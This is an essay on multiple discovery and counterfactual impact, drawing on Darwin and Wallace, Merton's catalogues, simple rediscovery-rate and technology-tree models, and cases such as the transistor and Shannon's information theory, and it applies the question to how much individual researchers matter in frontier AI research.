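# Simultaneous discovery and the role of individuals in AI research progress

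## Multiple discovery, technology trees and counterfactual impact

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus; Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed nearly simultaneous patent applications for the telephone. Historians and sociologists have long argued over such cases because the cases bear on how much any one researcher matters. A discoverer's absence would change little if someone else was about to find the same thing, but it might change a great deal otherwise. The same argument now applies to artificial intelligence research, where a few companies train the most capable systems, and where people who fund or join safety research want to know whether their work leads to anything that would not have happened without it.

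### Darwin and Wallace

By June 1858 Charles Darwin had been collecting material on species for some twenty years and had published nothing on natural selection. He had a sketch from 1842, a longer essay from 1844 that his friend the botanist Joseph Hooker had read, and a summary he had sent to the American botanist Asa Gray in September 1857. Then he received a manuscript that the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace had written that February at Ternate, in what is now Indonesia. On 18 June Darwin wrote to the geologist Charles Lyell, who had warned him that this might happen, and called it the most striking coincidence he had ever seen (*To Charles Lyell*). He said that Wallace could not have made a better short abstract of the 1842 sketch, and that Wallace's terms matched his own chapter headings. A week later, in a second letter *To Charles Lyell*, he added that his 1844 essay covered everything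 in Wallace's pages more fully. The only difference he saw was that he had come to the idea through what breeders do with domestic animals.

Lyell and Hooker settled the question of priority by sending Darwin's and Wallace's papers to the Linnean Society of London, which heard them on 1 July 1858. *From J. D. Hooker and Charles Lyell to the Linnean Society* states that Darwin and Wallace had conceived the theory "independently and unknown to one another".

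The case that Darwin and Wallace discovered natural selection independently holds up well, although they were in contact. The editors' notes to Darwin's letter of 18 June 1858 show that the two men corresponded and that each knew the other was working on species. That January, Wallace had told a friend that Darwin's big book might save him the trouble of writing more on his own hypothesis. Scholars also dispute when Wallace's manuscript reached Darwin, and some put it in May or early June. But Darwin's 1844 essay and his letter to Gray both predate Wallace's paper, and Darwin did not believe that Wallace had taken his views from anything in their letters. Independent discoveries like this one raise the questions of whether any discovery would have come anyway and how soon.

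### Multiples, singletons and the catalogues

The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, used the word *multiples* for independent discoveries of the same thing, even if they were decades apart. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's results remained unknown after his death in 1810, and other people rediscovered them.

The opposite of a multiple is a *singleton*. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's work, quotes his definition of a singleton as a discovery "made only once in the history of science". Nobody can search the whole of history, so in practice a singleton is a discovery with only one *known* discoverer, whether a person or a team.

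A discovery that looks like a singleton, made by only one person, may be one that others would have made if publication hadn't stopped them. Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that the people best placed to find a result themselves are also likely to hear that someone has found it, and then stop looking. If Darwin's book had appeared in 1857, for example, Wallace might never have written his essay, and natural selection would now look like a singleton. Merton went further and treated singletons in general as multiples that publication had prevented. On this view, as a reviewer in the London Review of Books puts it, the singletons were what needed explaining.

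Lists of multiples are older than the term. Merton names Macaulay, Comte, Engels, Einstein and mid-nineteenth-century editorial writers for the London *Times* among those who had noticed the pattern, and he traces the main ingredients of the idea to Francis Bacon. He thought it fitting that people kept independently discovering independent discovery. The modern catalogues start with the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber's 1917 paper "The Superorganic". In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?" with a list of 148 cases, which Merton rounds to 150. Norman Storer, introducing a 1973 collection of Merton's papers, counts that article among the work that Merton's early studies of science built on.

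*Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (Merton, 1961) used a larger set of cases, which later accounts put at either 264 or 261. Two years later, Merton complained that the theory had been repeated for forty years without advancing beyond Ogburn and Thomas. Part of the trouble is that a list of multiples proves that they happen but not how often, because its compilers never counted the discoveries that had a single discoverer.

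### Counterfactual impact as time gained

The *counterfactual impact* of a person or team is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. For a discovery that someone else would eventually have made, the natural measure of this difference is how much earlier the world got it.

Suppose the discoverer never starts, and let *p* be the *rediscovery rate*, the chance per year that someone else finds the result. The chance that no one has found it after *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The wait lasts at least one year, and with probability 1 − *p* it then starts over, so the mean wait *W* in years satisfies *W* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*W*, which gives *W* = 1/*p*.

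| Rediscovery rate per year | Mean wait | Still missing after 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 25% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |
| 5% | 20 years | 90% | 60% | 36% |
| 3% | 33 years | 94% | 74% | 54% |
| 2% | 50 years | 96% | 82% | 67% |

At a yearly rate of 50%, the discoverer has brought the result forward by about two years. At 5% the average gain is twenty years, but the spread is wide. The chance that someone else has found the result passes one half in the fourteenth year, and in more than a third of cases nobody has found it after twenty. The bottom two rows are from Clancy, who considers 2–3% a plausible yearly rate for ordinary academic papers, based on how often researchers find that a rival has published first. If a project takes two years, the same risk of being beaten to publication implies half the yearly rate, and the share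 of results still missing after twenty years rises to 74–82%.

Clancy attaches two warnings to this calculation. First, the rate may change over time. It could rise as neighbouring knowledge fills in, or fall as researchers move on to other problems. Second, the rate differs between results. Suppose that half of a field's results have a rate of 50% and the other half a rate of 5%. Anyone who puts the average rate of 27.5% into the formula will conclude that almost no results would still be missing after twenty years. In fact about 18% would be, nearly all of them from the slow half. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular discovery, and the rates for the most important results may well differ from the average.

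There is also the question of where *p* comes from. Merton observed that the record of a multiple names the people who succeeded and leaves out everyone who worked on the same problem and failed. Nobody knows, he wrote, how many scientists of what ability a problem needs before a solution within a given time becomes likely. Some arithmetic shows why this matters. If ten groups work independently and each has a 6.7% chance of success per year, then the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.933^10, or about 50%. Cut the ten groups to one, and the mean wait goes from two years to fifteen. Merton had research funding in mind: an agency that pays for only one group per problem, so as to avoid duplication, can turn a discovery that was nearly certain into one that is not. (Real groups are less independent than this, since they often get stuck for the same reason.)

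In academic science, by contrast, most of the credit goes to whoever is first, by whatever margin. A team that publishes a month ahead of a rival with the same result gets the prize, even though it brings the result forward by only a month. A team that solves a problem nobody else was looking at may get much less attention for bringing its result forward by twenty years. The value of the result matters too. Getting something worth 10 units a year two years earlier gains 20 units, while getting something worth 2 units a year twenty years earlier gains 40. Cavendish is the extreme case of being first without speeding up discovery. He was often first by a long way, but nobody heard about some of his results until others had found them again, so those results gained roughly no time.

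Even for Darwin, the size of the lead depends on which event is dated. He wrote down his first version of the theory sixteen years before Wallace did, but their work was first presented publicly on the same day, at the Linnean Society. Wallace's essay also reached print through Darwin, because Wallace had sent it to him and asked him to pass it to Lyell if he thought it important enough. The thought experiment that removes Darwin therefore also removes the route by which Wallace's essay was actually published.

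### Technology trees and how a frontier model is made

A *technology tree* is a graph in which each invention is a point, with arrows running to it from the earlier inventions it requires. An invention is within reach once all of its requirements exist. Until then, its rediscovery rate is close to zero, no matter how many people want it.

*Classics in Historiography of Science* makes the same point about demand using the problem of finding longitude at sea, which was pressing for seventeenth-century navigators. One approach, calculating position from the Moon's motion, had to wait for Newton's mechanics, and even then the accuracy of astronomical measurements limited it. The technology tree also complicates estimates of how much time an early discovery saves. If an invention needs both A and B, and B is ten years away, finding A two years early does not make the invention arrive sooner.

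*Frontier models*, the most capable general AI models at a given date, sit at the end of many such arrows. The language models among them are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first and longest stage of training, a program feeds the network text one fragment at a time, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts every parameter to make the error slightly smaller. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. In a second stage, developers train the network further on worked examples, on human or automated ratings of its answers, and on tasks such as mathematics and programming where software can check the result. This stage turns the text predictor into an assistant that can follow instructions and carry out tasks.

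*Training compute is* the number of arithmetic operations used in the whole training process. A common rule of thumb for the standard design is that the first stage takes six operations per parameter per fragment of text. A network with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion fragments, therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. Work on that scale requires many thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, which is the main reason so few organisations can attempt it.

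A model's performance depends on methods as well as compute. These methods include the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting parameters, and the design of the second stage. Researchers often express the value of a better method as a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If a new method needs 10^24 operations to match performance that used to take 3 × 10^24, its gain is 3. Performance also depends on the quantity of text, the work of filtering it, and the tasks that developers build for the second stage.

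Large training runs also depend on staff. The largest runs cost too much to repeat, so researchers try ideas on small models and bet on which will still work at full size. Skill in choosing which ideas and experiments are worth trying is called *research taste*, and it is one of the main reasons to think individuals might matter. Engineers have to keep the chips busy and recover from hardware failures during a run.

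A new model usually differs from the previous one in all of these respects at once, so it is hard to tell what caused an improvement. Methods also spread between companies through papers, departing employees and products, a process economists call *spillover*. A company can be first with a method that its rivals would have had within months, or it can lead mostly because it bought more chips.

### Whether, when and in what form

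People who argue about whether a discovery was inevitable often conflate three questions: whether someone else would have made it, when, and in what form. Form includes the version of the idea, the other ideas it was combined with, and its reputation. Even if someone else would eventually have made the discovery, the person who made it can still have greatly affected when it arrived and what form it took.

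In *Darwin Deleted*, extracted in Popular Science as *What If Darwin Had Never Existed?* (2013), the historian Peter Bowler imagines Darwin washed overboard from HMS *Beagle* in December 1832. He argues that the theory of evolution would still have emerged, and that biology would by now have roughly the same set of theories. But Wallace conceived his theory only in 1858, so any equivalent of the *Origin of Species*, which Darwin published in 1859, would have come years later. Bowler suspects that most biologists would not have noticed natural selection until the early twentieth century. In his account, theories centred on how organisms develop would have led from the start, and biologists would have fitted selection into them around the middle of the twentieth century.

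Bowler's ordering of events is plausible, but his dates are closer to guesses. Biologists did propose the theories that he thinks would have taken the place of Darwin's, and for a time those theories seemed to overshadow it. *Evolving Without Darwin* (Dentinger, 2014), a review of the book, also points to the greater power that these rival models would have had in a world without natural selection. But nobody can test what would have happened, and Bowler is open about wanting to show that racism and ideologies of struggle would have flourished without Darwin's theory. A late arrival for natural selection suits that argument.

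Bowler also says that Wallace's theory was not the same as Darwin's, whereas Darwin, on reading Wallace's manuscript, could hardly tell it from his own. Both can be right, because Darwin was comparing a short essay with his own early sketch, while Bowler is comparing the two men's whole understanding of evolution and its implications. Natural selection is a multiple if it is described in a sentence, but Darwin alone developed the full argument of the *Origin*, with its years of evidence from pigeon breeders and barnacles.

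## The case that discoveries come when their prerequisites are in place

The simplest explanation for multiples is that a discovery comes within many people's reach once everything it depends on exists. Ogburn and Thomas cited the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. They asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants*, 2010). In *Social change with respect to culture and original nature* (1923), Ogburn compared the growth of technology to compound interest, because each new invention adds to the stock that people use to make the next ones.

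Ogburn's research associate S. Colum Gilfillan went further. The two men were, according to *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), among the first academics to study technological innovation systematically, and Storer credits Gilfillan's *The Sociology of Invention* (1935) with almost forty social principles of invention. Gilfillan saw "no indication that any individual's genius has been necessary to any invention" of importance. (His sentence is now an epigraph to Technology and Society's *Do Individuals Matter in the Shape and Direction of Technological Change?* (2025), an essay that argues the opposite.)

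Merton made the more careful claim that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once both the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Later versions of the argument often drop the condition about attention, though it matters a great deal.

### Forestalled multiples

Singletons, or discoveries made only once, look like an obvious problem for this view, unless they are what John Hedley Brooke, summing up Merton in the London Review of Books, calls "merely forestalled multiples", which others would have made if the first discovery hadn't become known.

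Merton's evidence was that scientists care intensely about priority, which would make little sense if they thought nobody else could find the same thing. Kelly reports the same of every inventor he has known. He also quotes a 1949 note in which the mathematician Jacques Hadamard describes dropping a set of questions after seeing several other authors start on them.

Forestalling certainly happens, but it is much harder to show that it explains every singleton, because the evidence would have to come from rivals who stopped. Anyone can attribute any singleton to forestalling, so no list of singletons could count against the claim. The evidence from behaviour also comes mostly from crowded problems, since someone working alone on a neglected question has nobody to race and leaves no record of racing.

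According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton held that a scientific genius does the work of many lesser scientists, and so speeds science up without being indispensable to it. Kelly gives the example of the physicist Lord Kelvin, who made thirty discoveries that other people also made independently.

### What Kelly thinks is inevitable

Kelly claims only that once the required technologies exist, the next one follows, which is a narrower claim than his vocabulary suggests. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier web version of his chapter, compares a society's technology to a supersaturated solution, in which a new invention crystallises as soon as the right idea drops in. But it also quotes Kroeber's warning against reading anything mystical into this, as if it had been determined from the beginning of time that the telephone would appear in the United States in 1876.

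Kelly also limits the claim to general concepts. Historians have found 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases. Kelly thinks the electric bulb was inevitable but the particular designs were accidents. He borrows a rough picture from the inventor Danny Hillis, in which perhaps 10,000 people think of a possibility, about 1,000 see how it might work, 100 work out the details, 10 get a device to run reliably, and usually only one gets the world to adopt it.

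Hillis's numbers are part of a metaphor, not measurements. Still, they imply that the person who has an idea has thousands of substitutes, while the person who gets it working has perhaps only nine, a difference that slogans about inevitability obscure.

### The argument applied to AI

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, extend the argument to AI and to civilisation as a whole. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now, and say that people discover the technology tree rather than forge it. Their example from AI is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough computing power for a model of that level first became available around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

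The three wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automating work. They begin with the company's choice between building AI agents that do entire jobs and building tools that assist workers. They conclude that the agents will arrive regardless of who builds them, that full automation is desirable, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it. They end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and help "accelerate the inevitable".

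A company that builds such agents benefits if people believe that abstaining would be pointless. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check each step. By inviting engineers, Mechanize also concedes a point, because if it can accelerate automation, then who works on automation affects when it arrives.

The economic psychologist Muthukrishna (2026) applies the idea more modestly in *The ‘lone genius’ myth is wrong and it’s holding back your business*. He calls the societies and networks through which people pass on what they know a "collective brain", and he regards new ideas as recombinations of what is already in it. He writes that any number of other people could have had the same success as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, if they had got there first.

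Muthukrishna also has a stake, though a smaller one, as chief science adviser to Electric Twin, whose product he recommends in the article. His historical evidence is calculus and natural selection, with nothing from the history of AI. The article therefore shows how the general argument would apply to AI's leaders, but adds no evidence that it does.

### The premises and their evidence

Put together, these writers' case looks like this:

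1. Inventions combine earlier inventions.
2. Once the parts exist, many people are able to see the combination.
3. Rewards draw enough of those people to try it.
4. So removing any one of them changes little.

Hardly anyone disputes that inventions combine earlier ones. As Barnett and colleagues point out, nobody can build a telescope before someone has learned to grind lenses. But an invention's prerequisites determine only the earliest date it can appear, and it might follow the last of them by a month or by a thousand years.

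The best evidence that many people can see the combination is a multiple whose discoverers had no contact. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, neither of whom knew of the other, both found a cheap way to make aluminium. Aluminium oxide melts at about 2,000°C, too hot for practical electrolysis (splitting a compound with an electric current), but it dissolves in molten cryolite, another mineral, at roughly half that temperature. Both men passed a current through this solution, and smelters still use their process. Generators powerful enough to supply the current had become practical only in the previous decade or so. The jet engine is almost as close a case. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran his engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his that April.

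Wartime secrecy created something closer to an experiment. Kelly describes work by the historian Spencer Weart on the four-factor formula, which physicists use to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction will keep going. Six teams found it separately, three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union. They were enemies or were keeping secrets from one another, so the formula could hardly have spread between them. But they shared pre-war physics, which should be enough if the argument is right. Even so, only two of the six used the formula in their experimental work, and the other four treated it as mere theory.

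These cases make it very plausible that someone else would soon have found *these* results. But like the old catalogues of multiples, they cannot show how common such results are.

The telephone mainly supports the premise about rewards. On 14 February 1876, Bell's lawyer filed a patent application and Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice that an inventor intended to apply for a patent. Barnett and colleagues say the patent office recorded Bell's papers fifth that day and Gray's thirty-ninth, but Kelly says Gray applied three hours before Bell. The order mattered because a valuable patent depended on it, and the two camps accused each other of espionage and bribery. That dispute makes the telephone weaker evidence of independent discovery than Hall and Héroult's case, but it shows how hard people will compete for a prize. People don't always recognise an invention's value, though. Gray's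 attorney advised him to drop his claim on the grounds that the telephone did not deserve serious attention.

Barnett and colleagues also draw evidence about rewards from governments that tried and failed to stop a technology. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, but its restrictions collapsed within about five years. Barnett and colleagues set aside nuclear power, which many countries have restricted, because coal and gas can do the same job. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and several countries built them. They also address human cloning, which nobody has pursued, arguing that it would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

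The distinction between technologies with and without substitutes is a good one, but it limits the argument. The argument works best for inventions that quickly bring a large advantage, and most scientific results do not bring one.

Multiples are evidence about individuals, but Barnett and colleagues draw a conclusion about humanity as a whole. If Héroult had died in childhood, Hall would still have found the process. It doesn't follow that people would have made aluminium this way if every government had banned it. Merton's condition about attention applies here, because the remaining searchers replace the missing one only if they are free to keep searching. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions can delay a technology, and their critics reply that the timing and order of technologies are worth trying to influence.

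### A technology tree with three inventions

One person's absence changes less when more people are looking for the same invention, as a small model of a technology tree shows. In the model, nobody can find an invention until all of its requirements exist. After that, its yearly chance of discovery rises with the number of independent searchers, by the same arithmetic as for Merton's ten groups.

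Suppose inventions A and B can be found straight away, while a third, C, requires both. Each searcher has a 5% chance of success per year. Ten people are looking for A and two for B, and another ten will start on C the year after both A and B exist.

| Searchers on A, B and C | Mean time until C exists | Delay to C |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 10 (nobody missing) | 13.1 years | none |
| 9, 2, 10 (one fewer on A) | 13.1 years | about 25 days |
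| 10, 2, 9 (one fewer on C) | 13.3 years | about 2.5 months |
| 10, 1, 10 (one fewer on B) | 22.7 years | 9.6 years |

Losing one of the ten people on A delays A by about two and a half months, but most of that delay doesn't carry over to C, because B is usually discovered after A. Losing one of the two people on B delays C by almost a decade. The tree is the same in every row and all the searchers are equally good, so prerequisites alone cannot make individuals replaceable.

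A good reply is that people switch problems. Suppose that as soon as either A or B exists, everyone who was looking for it joins the search for the other. C then arrives after 6.7 years on average, and starting with one fewer person on B delays C by a little over four months. The premise about rewards matters here because if people can see the bottleneck and have a reason to work on it, losing one of them causes much less delay.

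In the example, though, everyone knows that C needs B. Researchers often learn what was missing only after someone has supplied it, and until then they have no particular reason to work on it.

In the model, a genius in Merton's sense is a searcher who counts for several ordinary ones. Suppose the group working on C consists of five ordinary researchers and one person who is worth another five. Losing that person delays C by just under two years, compared with two and a half months for losing an ordinary member of a group of ten. Following the biographer Walter Isaacson, Kelly accepts that Einstein was perhaps ten years ahead on special relativity, and presents this as the most that even the greatest genius can manage. Ten years is still a long time, and someone who believes in individual influence could accept the same figure.

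### More combinations than anyone can test

In "Recombinant Growth" (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman turned the idea that inventions combine earlier ones into a model of economic growth. In his model, new ideas come from pairing old ones, and each successful pairing adds one to the stock. *n* ideas form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for ten ideas, 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand. The number of pairs soon exceeds anyone's capacity to test them, and from then on growth depends on the resources that go into testing.

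Part of this supports the inevitability view. It gives a mechanism for Ogburn's compound interest, and it means that a society will not run out of things to try because one person is missing. Different combinations may also serve the same purpose, so if nobody tries one, somebody may try another, and people get the benefit in a different form.

But the model also casts doubt on the premise that many people will see the same combination. If a hundred researchers each pick one of the 4,950 pairs at random, only about 1% of the pairs they test will have more than one tester. Random search would therefore hardly ever produce multiples.

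Researchers have similar training, read the same papers and apply for money to work on the same problems, so they concentrate on a small share of the possible combinations. The inevitability view may be close to right for discoveries within that share, but elsewhere the rediscovery rate could be very low, even when all the parts have been available for years.

The model also suggests that the view should fit early technology better than recent technology. When there are only ten ideas, people can try all 45 pairs, so any society that keeps trying will find much the same useful pairs. A thousand ideas make 499,500 pairs, so people have to choose which to try, and different societies may find different ones.

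### A map of the path taken

In the magazine Asterisk, the writer Étienne Fortier-Dubois describes his attempt to draw the actual technology tree. His historical tech tree has over 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and more than 1,700 connections. It is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that every link has a direction and no chain of links leads back to its start. He relied mainly on Wikipedia, and he generally includes a technology if it has its own page there. He dates each one to its first practical version where he can, but the right date isn't always clear. The light-emitting diode could go under 1927, when Oleg Losev made one in the Soviet Union, under 1962, when American companies reinvented it, or under 1968, when the first practical displays appeared.

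The tree is useful for tracing inventions to unexpected predecessors. Samuel Colt's revolver inspired the astronomer Pierre Janssen's "photographic revolver", which he built in 1874 to record Venus crossing the Sun. Étienne-Jules Marey followed with a photographic gun, and his design probably influenced the movie camera that Edison's laboratory produced in 1891.

This strongly supports the claim that inventions build on earlier ones. But the links record where inventors got their ideas rather than what an invention strictly requires. Someone could surely have built a movie camera in a world without revolvers. The map also has only about 1.1 links per technology, so it leaves out most of what any given invention needed.

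The tree also shows only what happened, with no nodes for things that people could have invented but didn't, and no count of those who tried and failed. Fortier-Dubois usually includes only the first of several independent inventions to avoid clutter, so the tree leaves out most multiples. He makes an exception where separate versions had different consequences, as with the three or four independent inventions of writing. A tree like this would look equally orderly whether history could have gone only one way or many, and Fortier-Dubois says that nobody can extrapolate from it to the next big technology.

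The dates can be used to test the claim by Barnett and colleagues that technologies routinely emerge soon after they become possible. Glass-blowing is about 2,000 years old, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans had built fully mechanical clocks. More than a thousand years passed between the most obvious prerequisite and the invention, perhaps because water clocks were good enough or because the hourglass needed something else that isn't in the tree. One such gap doesn't refute a claim about what usually happens, but it wouldn't appear in a list of simultaneous inventions.

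### Isolated societies

The boldest version of the argument compares whole societies instead of individual inventors. Barnett and colleagues write that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated farming, cities with street grids and central plazas, dyed cotton cloth, currency and a concept of zero. Both had monarchs, nobles, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution.

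The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia and Australia. Twenty-two of them also appeared in the Americas. Kelly compared the order in which they appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93 across the first three regions and 0.85 across all four, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of this ordering is to be expected, since nobody makes an axe before mastering blades, but there is no obvious reason why rock art always precedes sewing.

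The direct objection is that isolated societies also differed enormously. The Spanish had steel, guns, ocean-going ships and horses, and the Aztecs had none of them. Kelly himself points out in *Progression of the Inevitable* that archaeologists have found wheels in the ancient Americas only on toys. There were no carts, potter's wheels or rotating millstones, and nobody developed the hoe into a plough. This supports his argument that American technology was independent of the Old World's, but it also means that people separated for long enough can fail to invent some of the same highly useful machines.

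Defenders of the view can answer that they only ever expected an invention where its prerequisites were in place. The Aztecs had no oxen or horses, so a cart would have been much less useful to them. This answer is fair for carts and ploughs but weaker for the potter's wheel, which a potter can use without draft animals. And if defenders can name a missing prerequisite after the fact for every missing invention, their claim predicts nothing. To test it, someone would have to list an invention's prerequisites first, and only then check which societies had all of them and how long they took to invent it.

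The similarities are also less impressive than they look. Troeng's list contains only innovations that three regions all made, so it cannot show how many arose in just one. Barnett and colleagues describe their parallels in terms so general, such as "monumental stone architecture", that almost any two large states would match. And the Americas were not completely isolated at the start, since the first Americans brought tools and skills from Asia.

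People with similar needs do tend to arrive at similar basic technologies. Farming has several independent origins, and hunters in Borneo and the Amazon separately developed the blowgun, with much the same poisoned darts and even the same unusual way of holding it. But these parallel inventions can be far apart in time. Scribes in Mesopotamia were writing more than two thousand years before anyone in Mexico. Even if this tendency holds over millennia, one researcher could still change when a discovery is made by ten or twenty years.

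## The case that particular researchers change what is found

John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), argues in *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* (2024) that people who hope to make a difference should study discoveries that nobody else was close to making. Multiples help show which parts of history were predictable, but if a few researchers do bring discoveries forward by ten or twenty years, a catalogue of multiples is the wrong place to look for their work. Wentworth could find no list of the discoveries he recommends studying.

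### Leading the parade

Wentworth's companion essay, *Leading The Parade*, takes its title from the person who walks in front of a marching band. If that person turned down a side street, the band would be briefly confused and then continue along its route. Wentworth thinks most famous scientists were in this position, famous for being slightly ahead of everyone else, so fame is a poor guide to counterfactual impact.

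Wentworth looks for two signs that a discovery would soon have been made without its discoverer: somebody else made it earlier or at about the same time, or it came very soon after one of its prerequisites, such as a new instrument. A long gap after the prerequisites were in place suggests that the discoverer mattered more. He wants to estimate how many years each discovery would have been delayed without its discoverer, and he proposes making a large table of discoveries sorted by that number.

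Wentworth accepts much of the inevitability view. He believes that most major discoveries would have come fairly soon without their discoverers, and he wonders whether ten years is about the longest lead anyone has achieved. But he argues that if large leads are so rare, the few real ones deserve much more attention, and that ten years is an impressive result.

Wentworth may concede too much in the case of calculus. Leibniz's work shows that the world could have got calculus without Newton. Wentworth adds that somebody else would probably have found it soon even if both men had worked on other things, since it would be surprising if only two people were close. That is a reasonable guess, but the fact that two people discovered calculus isn't enough to establish it. If only five people in Europe could have invented calculus, losing two of them might have meant a long wait.

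### The transistor

The transistor, a device that amplifies or switches electric current, is Wentworth's example of a discovery with close rivals. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first one at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, by pressing two gold contacts against a slab of germanium. They demonstrated it to lab officials on 23 December 1947. The group had worried that outsiders, such as the semiconductor researchers at Purdue University, would patent it first. Their colleague William Shockley, unhappy at having missed out, devised a quite different design within months.

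Wentworth considers this almost as good as evidence of simultaneous discovery, but the transistor was in fact discovered simultaneously. According to the Computer History Museum's *Who Invented the Transistor?*, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker built a germanium amplifier with two point contacts in Paris in early 1948, independently of Bell Labs. Bell Labs didn't announce its device until that June, and Physics Today's *Herbert Mataré* confirms that the two men had not known about it. Both had worked on German radar during the war, Mataré on silicon and germanium components and Welker on purifying germanium. *How Europe Missed The Transistor* (Riordan 2005) calls the resemblance between the two devices uncanny.

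Without Bardeen and Brattain, someone else would have built a working transistor within months. It might have taken longer to reach the market, since Mataré and Welker did not have Bell Labs' backing.

### Information theory

Claude Shannon published his mathematical theory of communication in 1948, also at Bell Labs. Engineers had generally assumed that different kinds of signal needed different kinds of hardware. Shannon showed that any channel has a single capacity, measured in bits (yes-or-no choices) per second, and that any source of messages produces information at a rate measured in the same unit. He showed in his coding theorem that a suitable code can make errors as rare as desired if the rate is below the capacity, but that some errors are unavoidable if it is above.

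As evidence that nobody else was close, Wentworth points to a gap of twenty years. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had done the main earlier work in the 1920s, and Wentworth knows of nobody who got much further before Shannon. He also sees no new tool or demand that would explain the timing. Pierce (1973), a colleague who saw Shannon often after the war, gives some support in *The Early Days of Information Theory*. He recalled that communication engineers had a problem which none of them had managed to formulate. He wrote that Shannon's work "came as a bomb", and that many of the people who first discussed it didn't really understand it.

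But Rioul and Magossi (2014), in *On Shannon’s Formula and Hartley’s Rule*, describe at least six other people who published closely related results at about the same time. The result they had in common with Shannon was his formula for the capacity of a noisy channel:

*C* = *W* log₂(1 + *P*/*N*)

Here *W* is the bandwidth, or range of frequencies, in hertz, *P* is the signal power and *N* is the noise power. The mathematician Norbert Wiener derived the logarithm in this formula from probability theory, much as Shannon did. The others used a rougher argument. In the version by the engineer William Tuller, noise blurs the height of each pulse, so the number of heights a receiver can tell apart is only 1 plus the ratio of signal amplitude to noise amplitude. The logarithm of that number gives the bits per pulse, and a channel can carry 2*W* pulses per second.

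The rough argument comes surprisingly close to Shannon's result. For a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, Shannon's formula gives a capacity of about 29,900 bits per second. Amplitude is proportional to the square root of power, so the amplitude ratio is about 31.6, and Tuller's method gives 6,000 × log₂(32.6), or about 30,200. The formula was also the part of Shannon's work that communications engineers knew best, and several of them could evidently have produced something close to it.

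It is less clear how independently these people worked. Tuller said he had just completed his basic work in the spring of 1946 when he learned of Shannon's. Jacques Laplume, a French engineer, published in April 1948, before Shannon's paper came out. But according to I’MTech's *Claude Shannon, a legacy transcending digital technology*, some of the others drew on Shannon's earlier work, and all except Laplume were in contact with one another or went to the same conferences. Flandrin and Rioul write in *Laplume, sous le masque* that Tuller attended a 1947 symposium where Shannon presented his first results.

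More importantly, none of them had the coding theorem. Tuller's argument counts the pulse heights a receiver can roughly distinguish, but at that spacing noise would still cause frequent mistakes, and the argument doesn't show that a code could remove nearly all of them. *Wiener*, a chapter from a biography of Shannon, points out that Wiener's work also lacks an analysis of coding. Yet Wiener thought he was in a race. After a student mislaid Wiener's manuscript for five months, Wiener complained that he had lost priority and that Shannon, "one of my competitors", would publish first.

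Rioul and Magossi quote two later specialists. Robert McEliece wrote that the times were not ripe for information theory, while Lars Lundheim called the capacity formula a concept "whose time had come". Both can be right, because several people found the formula independently, but only Shannon is known to have discovered the coding theorem. Wentworth thinks the core ideas would have taken decades without Shannon. The earlier twenty-year gap supports that only weakly. By 1948 several researchers had recognised the need for such a theory, and the chance of someone else finding it in any given year had presumably risen, so a delay of several years is easier to defend.

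The practical effects are just as hard to date. Error-correcting codes add extra bits to a message so the receiver can repair errors. Telegraph operators had struggled with noisy lines for a century before Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, published the first efficient codes in 1950. The timing suggests Shannon's influence, but digital computers, which made such codes much more useful, arrived in the same decade, and Shannon's 1948 paper already cited one of Hamming's codes. Hamming may have needed Shannon's ideas, or both men may have been responding to the same problems at Bell Labs.

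### Mendel and Lorenz

Gregor Mendel worked out basic laws of inheritance by crossing pea plants and published them in 1866, but few people noticed. Several botanists arrived at the same laws in 1900. Because Mendel's paper had so little influence in between, the thirty-four-year gap is almost a direct measurement of how much later the laws would have been discovered without him. This is better evidence that nobody else was close to the same discovery than anyone has for Shannon.

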